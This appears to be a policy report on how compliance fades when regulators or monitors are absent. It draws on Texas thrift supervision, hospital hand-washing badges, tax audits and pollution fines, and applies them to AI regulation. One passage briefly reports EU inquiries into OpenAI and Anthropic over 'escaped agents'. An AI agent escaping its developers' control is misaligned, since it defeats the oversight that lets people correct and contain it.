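Manela (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, conference slides discussing the draft, found the evidence "quite convincing" but wanted closer comparisons because other shocks can affect a large region. Manela suggested using state-chartered thrifts as the control group or comparing institutions within the same city. State-chartered thrifts would make a poor control, because the same regional office supervised those with federal insurance, which in Texas meant all of them. Comparing thrifts with banks in the same city would have been an improvement.

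Manela also asked whether the result reflects "managers staring into the abyss" during a crisis. If desperation were the cause, one would expect a larger response among thrifts with less capital, and Kandrac and Schlusche did not find one. However, real capital was so thin across the industry that even the stronger thrifts may have had little to lose. Supervisors might matter less in a healthy industry.

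Restricting the study to federal charters makes it cleaner but less representative. The Texas task force reported that federal thrifts held only about 14 percent of the state's thrift assets at the end of 1986, and a former president of the Dallas bank told the task force that 95 percent of the problem institutions had state charters. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about the worst offenders.

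Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found a similar result after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time.

### Six weeks in 1986

From late 1984, the national regulator tried to stop the excesses by restricting growth and direct investments at weak thrifts and raising capital standards. These rules applied nationwide, yet the district's thrifts continued to add risk faster than thrifts elsewhere through 1985.

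In early 1986 the chairman of the Bank Board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for an intensive six-week inspection campaign. Ten of the eleven other districts sent people, according to a 2017 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche, but San Francisco kept its staff because California's thrifts were in trouble too. Many institutions received their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

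The district's extra risk-taking stopped when the visiting supervisors arrived, after a lapse of about 27 months. Kandrac and Schlusche's chart ends in June 1986, so the halt shows up within two quarterly reports at most. It happened even though the visiting supervisors did not know the thrifts or their managers. In longer data the gap later narrowed, possibly because the newly hired local supervisors were getting to know the institutions.

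The cause of the halt is less certain than the cause of the rise. Oil prices were falling and the southwestern economy was weakening, so thrifts may also have run out of plausible projects to finance. The comparison of Arkansas with Missouri cannot settle the question because its data end in June 1985.

The thrifts reacted much faster than the regulator could rebuild. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) notes that trainees would have needed years to match the senior staff who had left, and that taking staff from another region or agency would have created a shortage there. In a case like this, most of the recovery time is therefore spent rebuilding the regulator.

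### The loans were still there

The share of risky loans rose by an extra 7 percentage points in nine quarters, or roughly 0.8 points a quarter. When the supervisors returned, the extra growth fell to about zero, but the 7 points already added stayed on the books. Some of those loans had been unsound from the day the thrift made them, so later good behaviour could not make them sound.

The FDIC likewise says the stricter rules of 1984 and 1985 could curb future abuses but "could not reverse the losses already incurred". In January 1988, two years after the inspection campaign, 80 Texas thrifts under government control were together losing about $4.5 billion a year. Nationally, 190 thrifts failed that year, at an estimated cost of $46.7 billion. The whole crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

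The missing supervisors account for only part of the district's thrift failures. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 additional failures, costing the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They used thrifts in other districts to calculate how much each kind of risk raised the chance of failure, then applied the result to the extra risk in the southwestern district. This gives a rise of about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 percent elsewhere. The total is a rough estimate because a 5-point rise produces 24 failures only if it applies to nearly all of the district's 500 thrifts, and the researchers measured the extra risk only at the 170 or so with federal charters.

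Failures in the district were also unusually expensive. Between 1983 and 1990 the average cost, weighted by size, was 81 percent of a failed thrift's assets, compared with 36 percent in the next most expensive district. Commercial bank failures in the same five states cost 16 percent of assets, which was not unusual. The thrift failures cost more partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer and had time to make more bad loans. The insurance fund could also have closed them sooner, but closing a thrift meant paying its depositors, and the fund was short of money for closures throughout the country.

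### When the experts leave an AI regulator

An AI regulator could lose its capacity in the same way, without a change in the law or a hostile government. A few dozen evaluators might resign after a reorganisation or leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, as thrift examiners regularly did. The law and the agency would still exist, much as the AI Act exists in countries that have not yet appointed an authority to enforce it. Thrifts' behaviour in 1984 suggests that companies might first take more risk in matters of judgment, where they can satisfy the rule with a document that doesn't show the risk is under control.

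It would also be hard to organise an equivalent of the 1986 campaign for AI. The Bank Board could call on trained people who did the same job under the same rules in other districts, but few governments have a comparable reserve of AI evaluators. The damage might also be harder to find afterwards, because AI developers don't file standard accounts of the risks they take, unlike thrifts, which did so throughout the lapse.

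AI developers have weaker reasons to gamble than thrifts with insured deposits and almost no capital, since developers' investors could lose a lot and their reputations could suffer. Some of their risky decisions are also easier to reverse than a bad construction loan. For example, Anthropic was able to switch off two models in June 2026. But if thieves copy a model during a lapse, or a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, better security afterwards protects only the next model.

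## Hospital hand washing after electronic monitoring was removed

Power plants and savings banks stood to make money by complying less when nobody was watching, but nurses who walk past a hand sanitiser dispenser save only a few seconds. They also pass so many dispensers that using them should become automatic. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* cites an estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that a nurse can have up to 100 occasions for hand washing in a 12-hour shift. Caregivers also have strong reasons to wash their hands even without monitoring. Patients in US acute-care hospitals had more than 700,000 care-related infections in 2011, and about a tenth of the infected patients died during their stay.

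When hospitals removed a system that tracked each caregiver's hand washing, compliance fell back to its level before monitoring, and apparently slightly below it. If habit persistence (compliance that outlasts its incentive) is common anywhere, one would expect to find it in hospital hand washing.

### Counting the dispensers

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied a badge system in 71 units of 42 hospitals. More than 5,200 caregivers wore the badges. The data, from February 2010 to August 2013, cover over 20 million occasions when someone should have washed their hands.

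Each badge sent a radio signal to readers around the unit and at every soap or sanitiser dispenser, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). The system registered when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether anyone used the dispenser there. Managers received each caregiver's compliance rate and could discuss it with them. The system recorded most omissions, which had previously been unlikely to be noticed.

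Badges can't record what people did before they wore them, so Staats and colleagues compared the periods using a cruder measure, the number of times a day that anyone used a dispenser in the unit, divided by the number of beds. The dispensers could count uses before the badges were introduced and, in some units, after they were removed. Much like the satellite records of coal plants, these counts continued when the monitoring of individuals stopped.

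A dispenser count doesn't include the number of occasions for hand cleaning. Thirty uses per bed would mean 50 percent compliance on a day with 60 occasions per bed, but only 40 percent on a day with 75. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring and improving adherence* (2026), reporting from an intensive care unit with networked dispensers, notes that workloads and patients' needs vary widely. A unit that admitted fewer patients would seem to wash less even if every caregiver behaved as before.

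### Twenty months of improvement, then a slow decline

Dispenser use rose 62 percent at the launch, from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day, according to UCLA Anderson Review. RFID Journal gives a compliance rate instead, which rose from about 40 percent to about 55 percent, a relative increase of about 38 percent. The size of the effect differs between the two accounts, but it is large in both.

The badges probably caused the improvement. Hospitals activated them at different times over three years, and Staats and colleagues explain in a 2015 conference abstract that this let them separate the badges' effect from general trends or a public campaign. Workers without badges also showed no change. RFID Journal reports that 55 of 71 units improved.

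Even with the badges on, caregivers skipped hand washing on nearly half of the occasions that called for it. The chance of detection was high, so presumably they either expected few consequences if caught or were too busy to care.

Compliance kept rising after the launch and peaked in month 20. It then fell, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. Staats and colleagues calculated that at this pace it would take ten years to return to the level before the badges. That is a long extrapolation from little more than a year of decline, but it shows how gradual the decline was.

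The slow decline could mean that caregivers got used to the badges or learned from experience that managers rarely acted on the data. Such a decline isn't inevitable. In *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)*, a randomised trial on British wards, continuing feedback raised compliance by 13 to 18 percentage points in the intensive care units that carried it out, and the effect stayed fairly constant over time.

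### The fall after removal

Nine hospitals stopped using the badges in a total of 12 units during the study. RFID Journal reports that this usually happened after a year, when budgets tended to run out. The 2015 abstract mentions nine units, perhaps because not all 12 kept counting dispenser use.

In these units, compliance was about 46 percent before the hospitals introduced the badges. It rose while caregivers wore them and fell to about 44 percent after the hospitals withdrew them. UCLA Anderson Review reports a much steeper drop in dispenser use, from 35 to 28.4 uses per bed per day. But it also gives 28.4 as the pre-launch figure for the whole study, so one of the two may be an error. In all the accounts, compliance ended lower than it started.

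Some press coverage conflates this fall with the slow decline under monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* reported that compliance began to decline "after roughly two years, when electronic monitoring was stopped". The slow decline happened in units still using the badges, where compliance after three years was still far above its original level. The units that lost the badges typically lost them after a year, when average compliance under monitoring was still rising, so their fall can't simply be a continuation of the slow decline.

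Suppose a nurse wears a badge for a year and works 140 shifts, each with 60 occasions for hand washing. At 55 percent compliance, that nurse washes about 4,600 times, some 1,260 more than at 40 percent. Any routine this practice built was too weak to keep average compliance up without the badge.

Perhaps caregivers washed their hands too irregularly to form a habit. Habits develop when the same cue keeps leading to the same action, and these caregivers washed only about half the time when they entered a room. An earlier study by the same team, also described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that compliance fell from 43 percent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 percent at the end. Tiredness should affect an automatic action less. The badges may have led caregivers to make the effort to wash more often without making washing automatic.

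### Could the choice of units explain it?

Hospitals decided which units lost their badges, so those units may have differed from the rest. A hospital that runs out of money for badges may also be short of nurses, and overworked nurses might wash their hands less with or without monitoring. Hospitals also drop systems that don't work. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes one that an intensive care unit in Jerusalem removed after it failed. Removing a system that never changed behaviour shouldn't reduce hand washing, so this kind of selection would tend to hide the effect of removing monitoring.

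A bigger worry is that the units that later lost the badges started at 46 percent, compared with about 40 percent across the study. The period before the launch was short, at least 27 days according to RFID Journal and 17 according to UCLA Anderson Review. If compliance in some of these units happened to be unusually high then, it would have fallen towards the average anyway. Staff may also have washed more than usual in those weeks because they could see the new equipment and knew the launch was coming. Either effect could produce a gap of two percentage points, especially with only nine or twelve units.

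A general downward trend could have the same effect. Compliance fell over time during the British trial, and its researchers had to separate that trend from the effect of feedback. Staats and colleagues could make a similar adjustment because units started monitoring at different times, but they used far fewer units to estimate the effect of removing monitoring than the effect of launching it.

These doubts apply mainly to the last two points. Selection is much less likely to explain why the improvement disappeared, and smaller studies also found that compliance returned to its starting level. JBI (2021), a health research organisation, describes another badge system that a hospital removed after ten weeks. Infection-control staff recorded compliance of 73 percent before the system was introduced, 83 percent while it was in use and 73 percent in the four weeks after it was removed.

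That hospital ordered four litres of alcohol rub before electronic monitoring, ten during it and 2.5 after it was removed. The three periods lasted eight, ten and four weeks. If the orders cover the same weeks, weekly orders rose from 0.5 litres to 1 litre and then fell to about 0.6 litres, slightly above the original level. The badge system reported compliance of 98 to 100 percent, while staff observed 83 percent.

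Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, used cameras to measure hand hygiene in an Israeli intensive care unit. Compliance on camera was 41.5 percent in 2017. Nurses then openly observed the staff and gave them personal feedback, and compliance during open observation was about 64 percent. On camera in 2019–20 it was 42 percent, so compliance had again returned to its old level but not fallen below it.

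Within that total, however, compliance before sterile procedures rose from 13 to 52 percent, while compliance before touching a patient fell from 55 to 33 percent. The observing nurses had stressed sterile procedures, so part of their teaching may have lasted well after they stopped. The evidence is thin, because the researchers saw only 54 sterile procedures in the first period and 31 in the second, and the pandemic began before the study ended. Still, it suggests that people may retain a specific lesson even when their overall compliance returns to its old level.

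### Did caregivers lose their own motive?

Staats and colleagues attribute the fall in compliance below its starting level to crowding out, in which monitoring weakens people's own motive to comply. Before the badges, caregivers washed their hands to protect patients. With the badges, they may have begun to wash because the system was recording them. Dai said in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that both kinds of motivation were gone "when the external stimulus of monitoring was removed". RFID Journal adds that the original motive might not return immediately.

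But the researchers did not measure motivation, and Dai acknowledged that they lacked the data to examine the underlying psychology. Another finding is hard to reconcile with the theory. Units with higher compliance before the launch gained more from the badges, yet caregivers in those units presumably had the strongest internal motives and so the most to lose from crowding out. While the monitoring lasted, it seems to have reinforced those motives, or at least not to have weakened them enough to cancel its benefits. Any damage might still have appeared only after the badges were removed.

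RFID Journal offers another explanation, that caregivers took the removal as a sign that managers were no longer committed. A hospital that buys an expensive tracking system shows its staff that hand washing matters. If it then drops the system to save money, staff may reasonably conclude that hand washing matters less than they had thought, perhaps even less than they believed before the badges arrived. Compliance could then fall without any change in caregivers' inner motives.

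A more mundane explanation is that caregivers may have had less supervision after the badges were removed than before they were introduced. A hospital with an electronic system might stop sending people to observe hand washing or let its reminders lapse, then not restore those measures when it gave up the badges. Staats and colleagues did not study the management policies that accompanied the system, so they can't rule this out.

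An experiment could separate these explanations. Several hospitals would remove the badges at the same time, but half would explain why, keep publishing each unit's dispenser counts and have senior staff keep asking about the results. If compliance fell below its original level only in the other half, lost management commitment would be the better explanation. If it fell equally in both, crowding out would become more plausible. The daycare fines and laboratory games that support crowding out involve different people and incentives, so they can't establish whether it happens in hospitals.

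For now, the study is better evidence that monitoring did not create strong habits than that it caused crowding out. A return to 46 percent would have been enough to show that a year of monitoring left no lasting improvement. Only the further two-point drop requires crowding out or a similar explanation, and that drop is the least certain part of the result.

### How fast washing falls and recovers

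Two Canadian studies looked at how quickly hand washing changed. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) tested how long a human auditor's effect on hand washing lasts. Auditors stood openly at random places in two transplant wards for an hour at a time, while electronic dispensers counted every use.

In the room closest to the auditor, caregivers used the dispensers 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 times without an auditor. The effect was weaker further away and disappeared within an hour of the auditor leaving. An hour is too short to form a habit, so this result reflects how quickly people stop reacting to a visitor rather than how quickly they lose a routine. It also means that occasional inspections can greatly overstate ordinary compliance. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*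 found 40.3 percent compliance when no human observer was present, about 25 to 30 percentage points lower than with one.

*Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system on hand hygiene* (Pong, Fernie and Holliday, 2019) reports a study in one Toronto rehabilitation unit, where researchers repeatedly removed and restored a monitoring system. The system ran for four weeks in each of October 2016, April 2017 and October 2017. Counters on the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded how often people used them.

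Dispenser use rose significantly each time the system was reinstalled and fell over several weeks each time it was removed. Participation in the system also started high, declined during each four-week period and recovered at the start of the next one. Dispenser use rose again in the third deployment, so staff still responded to monitoring after seeing it removed twice.

| Study | Length of monitoring | After monitoring ended |
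|---|---|---|
| Vaisman and colleagues | one hour | no effect beyond the first hour |
| Pong and colleagues | four weeks, three times | use fell over several weeks |
| JBI | ten weeks | compliance back at 73% in the next four weeks |
| Staats and colleagues | typically a year | compliance slightly below its original level |

The effect of four weeks of monitoring faded more slowly than the effect of an hour. Habit could explain the difference, because a longer period gives people more time to form a routine. Another possible explanation is that caregivers can see an auditor walk away but may take longer to notice that an electronic system has gone or that nobody is asking about the results. The studies also used different wards and equipment. If habit simply grew stronger with time, a year of monitoring with badges should have had a larger lasting effect than it did.

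Pong and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence on recovery in any of the cases, because monitoring returned to the same unit twice. Compliance rose within a four-week deployment because staff needed no new skills to improve and the dispensers were still on the walls. They prefer to monitor intermittently, accepting lower compliance between deployments to keep people responsive when the system is on.

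### Personal habits and company procedures

Some safety work at AI companies resembles hand washing. An employee who reviews alerts about possible misuse makes many small decisions a day, and can save a few minutes by closing an alert without reading it properly, usually with no bad consequences. If reviewers take care mainly because their manager sees how they handle each alert, the hospital studies suggest that much of this extra care could disappear within weeks after the manager stops looking.

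A regulator's absence wouldn't automatically have that effect. In the hospitals, the employer monitored the caregivers, whereas an AI regulator monitors the company, which monitors its own staff. Reviewers experience no lapse if managers keep checking their work while the regulator is away. But if managers cut internal checks as soon as the regulator leaves, staff may also take this as a sign that the company never cared much about safety, as some caregivers may have done when their badges were removed.

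Companies can also build compliance into procedures that don't depend on anyone's habits. For example, a developer's release software can block a model's release until someone has uploaded its safety test results. Employees hired to test models will probably keep testing them until someone gives them other work. Stopping these procedures takes a decision, and often money or a difficult conversation, whereas nurses can stop washing their hands without deciding to. This is a good reason to expect company procedures to outlast individual habits.

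The direct evidence that organisations keep complying without monitoring is much weaker than the evidence on individuals. *Sustainability of a well-established hand hygiene program during the coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic* reports that compliance at the UNC Medical Center in North Carolina averaged 96.6 percent in 2019 and 96.7 percent in 2020, despite the pandemic. The hospital's programme was already well established, so routine may have helped. But observers kept watching and giving feedback throughout, and the pandemic gave staff a strong new reason to wash their hands. The result shows that an organisation can keep up its monitoring in a crisis, but not that compliance lasts without monitoring.

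The badge study contains a less encouraging example. Nine hospitals dropped the monitoring system in some of their units, even though one might expect an organisational procedure with equipment, a supplier and regular reports to managers to last.

Compliance with a company procedure may therefore hold steady until the next budget, reorganisation or software rewrite, and then drop sharply if nobody with authority wants to keep the procedure. A six-month lapse in AI enforcement might not affect a testing team, because its funding runs for a year. AI developers face some of these decisions with every new model.

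Procedures built into software can also become formalities. A release system that requires a test report will let a cursory one through unless someone reads it.

Researchers could one day use Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments as a partial baseline to look for crowding out at AI companies. If California or the EU enforced its rules for several years and then stopped, researchers could check whether developers still published as much about their safety work as in 2024, when much of it was voluntary.

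## How long a tax audit or a pollution fine goes on working

Most of the lapses described so far affected everyone under the same regulator or employer at once, so they provide little evidence on whether those who were recently checked behave differently from those who never were. Studies of tax audits and water-pollution fines come closer to separating specific deterrence (the effect on the party that was checked), which the tax research measures, from general deterrence (the effect on everyone else), which a study of paper mills measures. The authorities in both fields kept working throughout, so the results are only limited evidence about a lapse.

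### Random audits of British taxpayers

Around 9 million people in the UK, including the self-employed, landlords and many pensioners, filed their own income tax returns in the 2000s. Each year the tax authority, HMRC, audited 2.8 percent of them because something suggested a risk, and another 0.04 percent at random. It did not tell taxpayers which kind of audit they were getting. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used the random audits to study what people reported in later years.

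Random selection matters because targeting can distort the measured effect of audits. Suppose HMRC audits a plumber whose reported profit has fallen from £40,000 to £25,000. If his profit fell because he broke his leg, and it recovers the next year, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the audit with £15,000 of newly declared income. If HMRC targets the most determined evaders, the comparison could instead understate the effect. When HMRC picks taxpayers at random, those it audits differ from the rest only by chance, so any lasting gap between the groups is probably due to the audits.

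HMRC selected more than 53,000 cases for audit over eleven tax years. For each, Advani and colleagues drew six taxpayers whom HMRC could have selected that year but did not. HMRC was short of staff and audited only about two-thirds of the people it selected, and it may have left out the less promising cases. The researchers therefore compared the average amounts reported by everyone selected, audited or not, with those reported by taxpayers not selected, and multiplied the difference by 1.5 to estimate the effect of an actual audit.

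The average audit brought in about £830 directly. Over the next five years, the average audited taxpayer reported £1,230 more in tax than they would have without the audit. The effect peaked two years after the audited tax year, partly because audits ended on average 14 months after the taxpayer had filed, and by then many had already filed another return. It remained statistically significant for five years and had almost disappeared by the eighth. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit to this later change in reporting.

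The effect may be larger in the United States. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) also used random audits and found that later revenue was at least three times the initial amount.

How long an audit's effect lasted depended on the type of income. For self-employment profits and dividends, it was gone after about four years. For pensions, about 80 percent of the peak effect remained six years later. The estimates for each type are noisy, so Advani and colleagues also compared sources of income within the same person's returns. The effect lasted longer for the steadier source in eight of ten pairings, which would happen by chance about 5.5 percent of the time.

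Only people with errors in their returns changed their behaviour after an audit. Four years later, the audit had raised their chance of reporting more tax than before by 13 to 14 percentage points. The effect was about the same whether or not they had paid a penalty.

### Information that someone has to use

Advani and colleagues conclude that the audits mainly changed what HMRC knew. A pension pays much the same every year, so an auditor who has seen it once knows roughly how much the next return should report. When a self-employed person reports a lower profit, last year's audit can't show whether the profit really fell. If audited taxpayers had instead learned that penalties were harsher than they thought, the audits' effect should have been permanent. If they had come to believe that HMRC was watching them more closely, the effect should have faded equally fast for every kind of income.

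A simplified version of their model shows how this works. A taxpayer hides an amount of income e, taxed at rate τ. The chance of detection, p(e), rises with the amount hidden, and the penalty is θ times the evaded tax. The expected gain from evasion is

τe × [1 − (1 + θ) × p(e)]

If each £1,000 of hidden income raises the chance of detection by 5 percentage points, and the penalty equals the evaded tax (θ = 1), a taxpayer gains most by hiding £5,000. If an audit doubles the increase to 10 points, the most profitable amount to hide falls to £2,500. It gradually rises back towards £5,000 as HMRC's information goes out of date.

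In a visible lapse, the chance of detection is zero however much HMRC learned earlier, so the taxpayer gains by hiding as much as possible. If Advani and colleagues are right about the cause, the five-year effect depends on HMRC continuing to compare new returns with old information. It would survive a lapse only if taxpayers expected HMRC to come back and examine the returns it had missed. The five-year effect is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears that compliance lasts without a regulator.

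### Companies that grew bolder

US corporations, by contrast, gradually became more aggressive about tax for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so, according to *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015).

The researchers mainly measured the effective tax rate, roughly the tax a company pays as a share of its earnings. A low rate can reflect legal tax planning as well as evasion, so the study does not show how many companies broke the law. Conference slides by the same team, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (2013), describe 8 million yearly observations, about 250,000 of them connected to an audit. Audited companies went about 3.9 years between audits.

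Large companies get more audits and also pay higher effective tax rates, so a simple comparison makes audits appear to raise tax payments. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, audits were associated with lower payments.

The researchers compared each company's later tax rate with its rate before the audit closed, a period that presumably includes the audit itself. A company may be unusually careful during an audit, so some of its later aggressiveness may just be a return to normal.

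Companies also became more aggressive about taxes after audits that raised their tax bills, which the team thought was because the companies had learned how small the penalties were. But companies appeared to be less aggressive after their first audit.

The same team got a result closer to the British one when it studied random audits of individual Americans. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker et al., 2018) reports that audits raised tax payments substantially in the following years, but that the effect was short-lived where no third party, such as an employer, reported the income to the tax authority. The effect was also weaker for sophisticated taxpayers, and corporations with their own tax departments are presumably among the most sophisticated.

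### Hiding in the bomb crater

In laboratory experiments, people often evade more tax right after an audit. Participants typically receive an income in each round, decide how much to report, and face a random audit with a fine for evasion. Luigi Mittone, who reported an early result of this kind, called it the "bomb-crater" effect. *Misperception of chance and loss repair* (Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, 2007) explains that the name refers to soldiers under fire who hid in fresh craters because they thought another bomb was unlikely to fall in the same place soon. After several rounds without an audit, participants begin to expect one again and compliance recovers.

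If each audit is an independent draw, it is a mistake to believe that an audit is less likely right after another one. A participant with a one-in-five chance of an audit in every round faces the same chance in the round after an audit. But *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits* (Mittone, 2017) found that compliance after an audit also dropped among participants who judged the odds correctly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Some people may evade more to win back what the last audit cost them.

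The effect does not always appear, even in the laboratory. Kasper and Alm found no strong average response to audits, although participants whose reports had been correct became substantially less compliant in the next round. Advani and colleagues looked for a similar drop among British taxpayers and found none, even among those whose returns had been correct.

One reason for the difference may be that laboratory participants have less to learn. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) points out that they normally know the tax rates and penalties from the start. A real taxpayer may discover during an audit that an expense was never deductible, and stop claiming it.

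### How one audit can push both ways

The chance of being caught in a given year is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditors find the problem. An audit can make another audit less likely but also make auditors more likely to find the problem if they return. The table follows an imaginary company that expects an audit about every four years.

| | Expected chance of an audit | Chance that auditors find the problem | Chance of being caught |
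|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| One year after | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Four years after | 50% | 80% | 40% |

After an audit, the auditors know where to look, but the company doesn't expect them back for a while. It therefore takes more risks in the first year and fewer as the next audit approaches, much like the corporations that DeBacker and colleagues studied. A British plumber has no such timetable. If he thinks his chance of an audit is about the same every year, the only change is that the auditors now know where to look, so he immediately starts evading less.

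A company that has just been audited and expects the next audit to be years away may already have relaxed its compliance before monitoring lapses. This complicates the prediction that recently punished companies will keep complying longest during a lapse.

### One fine and 217 paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured how a fine affects companies that did not receive it. It followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they released into the water, and inspectors visited each mill about once a year. The mills committed 423 recorded violations, but the authorities issued 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

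In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all the mills under the same authority in that state. In the second year the reduction was about 27 percent, but that estimate is not statistically significant, so the effect may have disappeared by then. The first-year reduction at the fined mill itself was only slightly larger, at 67 percent, and the difference is not statistically significant.

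The size of the fine had only a small effect on violations. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by 0.11 percent, which implies that doubling a fine would cut them by roughly 7 percent. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, but the data included only 44 of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Regulators do not fine mills at random, so some of the improvement may have other causes. They tend to fine a mill after an unusually bad period, and its record would probably have improved anyway. Such a recovery does not easily explain why neighbouring mills improved almost as much. A new state government that cracked down on pollution in several ways at once could explain it, because the fine would be only one of its measures.

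The mills reported their own emissions, so if a neighbour's fine frightened them into hiding violations, concealment would look like compliance in the data. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees could also go to prison for false reporting.

British taxpayers responded to audits with or without a penalty, whereas the mills responded to fines but not detectably to warnings. The difference makes sense because an audit told HMRC things it had not known, while the pollution authorities already had each mill's monthly figures. The mills didn't know whether anyone would act on those figures. Fines are also public, while tax audits are usually private, so neighbours can react much more easily to a fine than to an audit.

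The fall from 64 to 27 percent happened while inspectors were still visiting and nobody had announced an end to fines, so it shows how a regulator's reputation fades when it does nothing new. That is closer to a hidden lapse than a visible one. In a visible lapse, when everyone knew that the federal inspectors had gone home, coal plants polluted more within a month.

### Ten firms, one of them fined

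An example with illustrative numbers shows how much compliance each effect might preserve. Suppose ten firms answer to one regulator. Without fear of punishment, each would break the rules once a month, for a total of 120 breaches a year. The regulator fines one firm and then stops enforcing.

Suppose the general effect prevents two-thirds of all breaches in the first year after the fine and a quarter in the second, roughly as at the paper mills. Suppose also, very generously, that the fined firm never breaks the rules again.

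| | Breaches prevented by the general effect | Extra breaches prevented at the fined firm | Total, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lapse unnoticed | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Second year, lapse unnoticed | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Second year, lapse visible | 0 | 12 | 12 |

One year into an unnoticed lapse, the general effect on the other nine firms has faded, while the fined firm's memory is still perfect. The general effect nevertheless prevents more than three times as many breaches as the specific effect on the fined firm, because nine firms would otherwise commit more breaches than one.

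If the firms know that nobody is enforcing the rules, the general effect disappears, leaving only the specific effect of 12 breaches at the fined firm. Even that is optimistic, because a firm that behaved like the US corporations might take more risks after being punished, which would make the specific effect negative.

The result also depends on how many firms the regulator has reached. If it had fined all ten, and each had reacted as well as this one, the specific effect could prevent all 120 breaches in a visible lapse. Specific deterrence therefore has more potential in an industry small enough for the regulator to deal with every firm directly.

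### Frontier developers have hardly been tested

Only about a dozen frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, so a well-staffed regulator could examine each of them every year, whereas HMRC randomly audited 4 taxpayers in 10,000.

No fines against developers have been publicly reported so far under either the EU's rules for general-purpose models or California's SB 53. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their escaped agents, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's lawsuit against OpenAI is pending. Nobody can yet measure how long a penalty under these rules affects a developer's compliance.

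The AI Office's information requests of August 2026 are the closest equivalent to an inspection. The evidence from paper mills suggests that letters without fines will achieve little. But the mills had dealt with their regulators for years, while AI developers had very little evidence of how the AI Office would act, so its first letter may change their expectations more than another warning from a familiar regulator would.

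The same reasoning suggests that the first fine could have a large effect on other companies. But the 64 percent figure should not be carried over, because the mills all had numerical limits on the same two pollutants, so a manager could easily compare a neighbour's offence with the mill's own record. A developer that had failed to justify a change in its safety framework might learn very little from another developer's fine for careless security testing.

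Some of what a regulator learns from an inspection will also go out of date faster than the rest. A developer's defences against theft may stay much the same for a year or two, somewhat as pension income does. Test results for one model may be a poor guide to the next, which could arrive within months, so the effect of checking them might fade faster than the effect of audits on self-employed taxpayers did.

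The AI Office could start to measure these effects by choosing at random which models to examine first. There are few developers, but they release many models. Researchers could then compare how developers behaved after an examination with how others behaved without one. The comparison would probably understate the benefit, because developers watch each other closely and those not yet examined might improve too.

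## Arrangements that keep rules followed while the enforcer is absent

An AI regulator may lose staff, budget or political backing, but legislators can make rules depend less on its presence on any given day. They can let the regulator punish old breaches when it returns, or arrange for machines, employees or outsiders to monitor compliance while it is away.

### Fines that reach back

Even if p (the perceived chance of detection) is zero during a lapse, a company may expect a look-back penalty for the breach once enforcement returns. It complies if

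q × F + R > C

where q is the chance, as the company sees it, that enforcement returns and reaches back to this breach. Suppose compliance costs a provider €2 million and the fine would be €15 million, the EU maximum for a provider with a turnover below €500 million. If q is 30 percent, the expected fine is €4.5 million. The company complies even if its reputation would not suffer at all (R is zero). It would do so at any q above about 13 percent.

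Suppose the company sees a 90 percent chance that the regulator gets its powers, a two-in-three chance that the law lets the regulator punish old breaches, and an even chance that the regulator finds and pursues this one. All three must happen before the company pays, so q, the chance that it pays, is 30 percent. If the company's lawyers then put the chance that the law covers old breaches at only one in four, q falls to about 11 percent and the expected fine to €1.7 million. That legal doubt is enough to make the company stop complying, even though nothing about the regulator has changed.

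That doubt exists in the EU. Most of the AI Act's chapter on penalties took effect on the same day as the duties for new general-purpose models. Article 101, which contains the fines for providers of these models, did not, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. The duties therefore applied for a year before the fines did.

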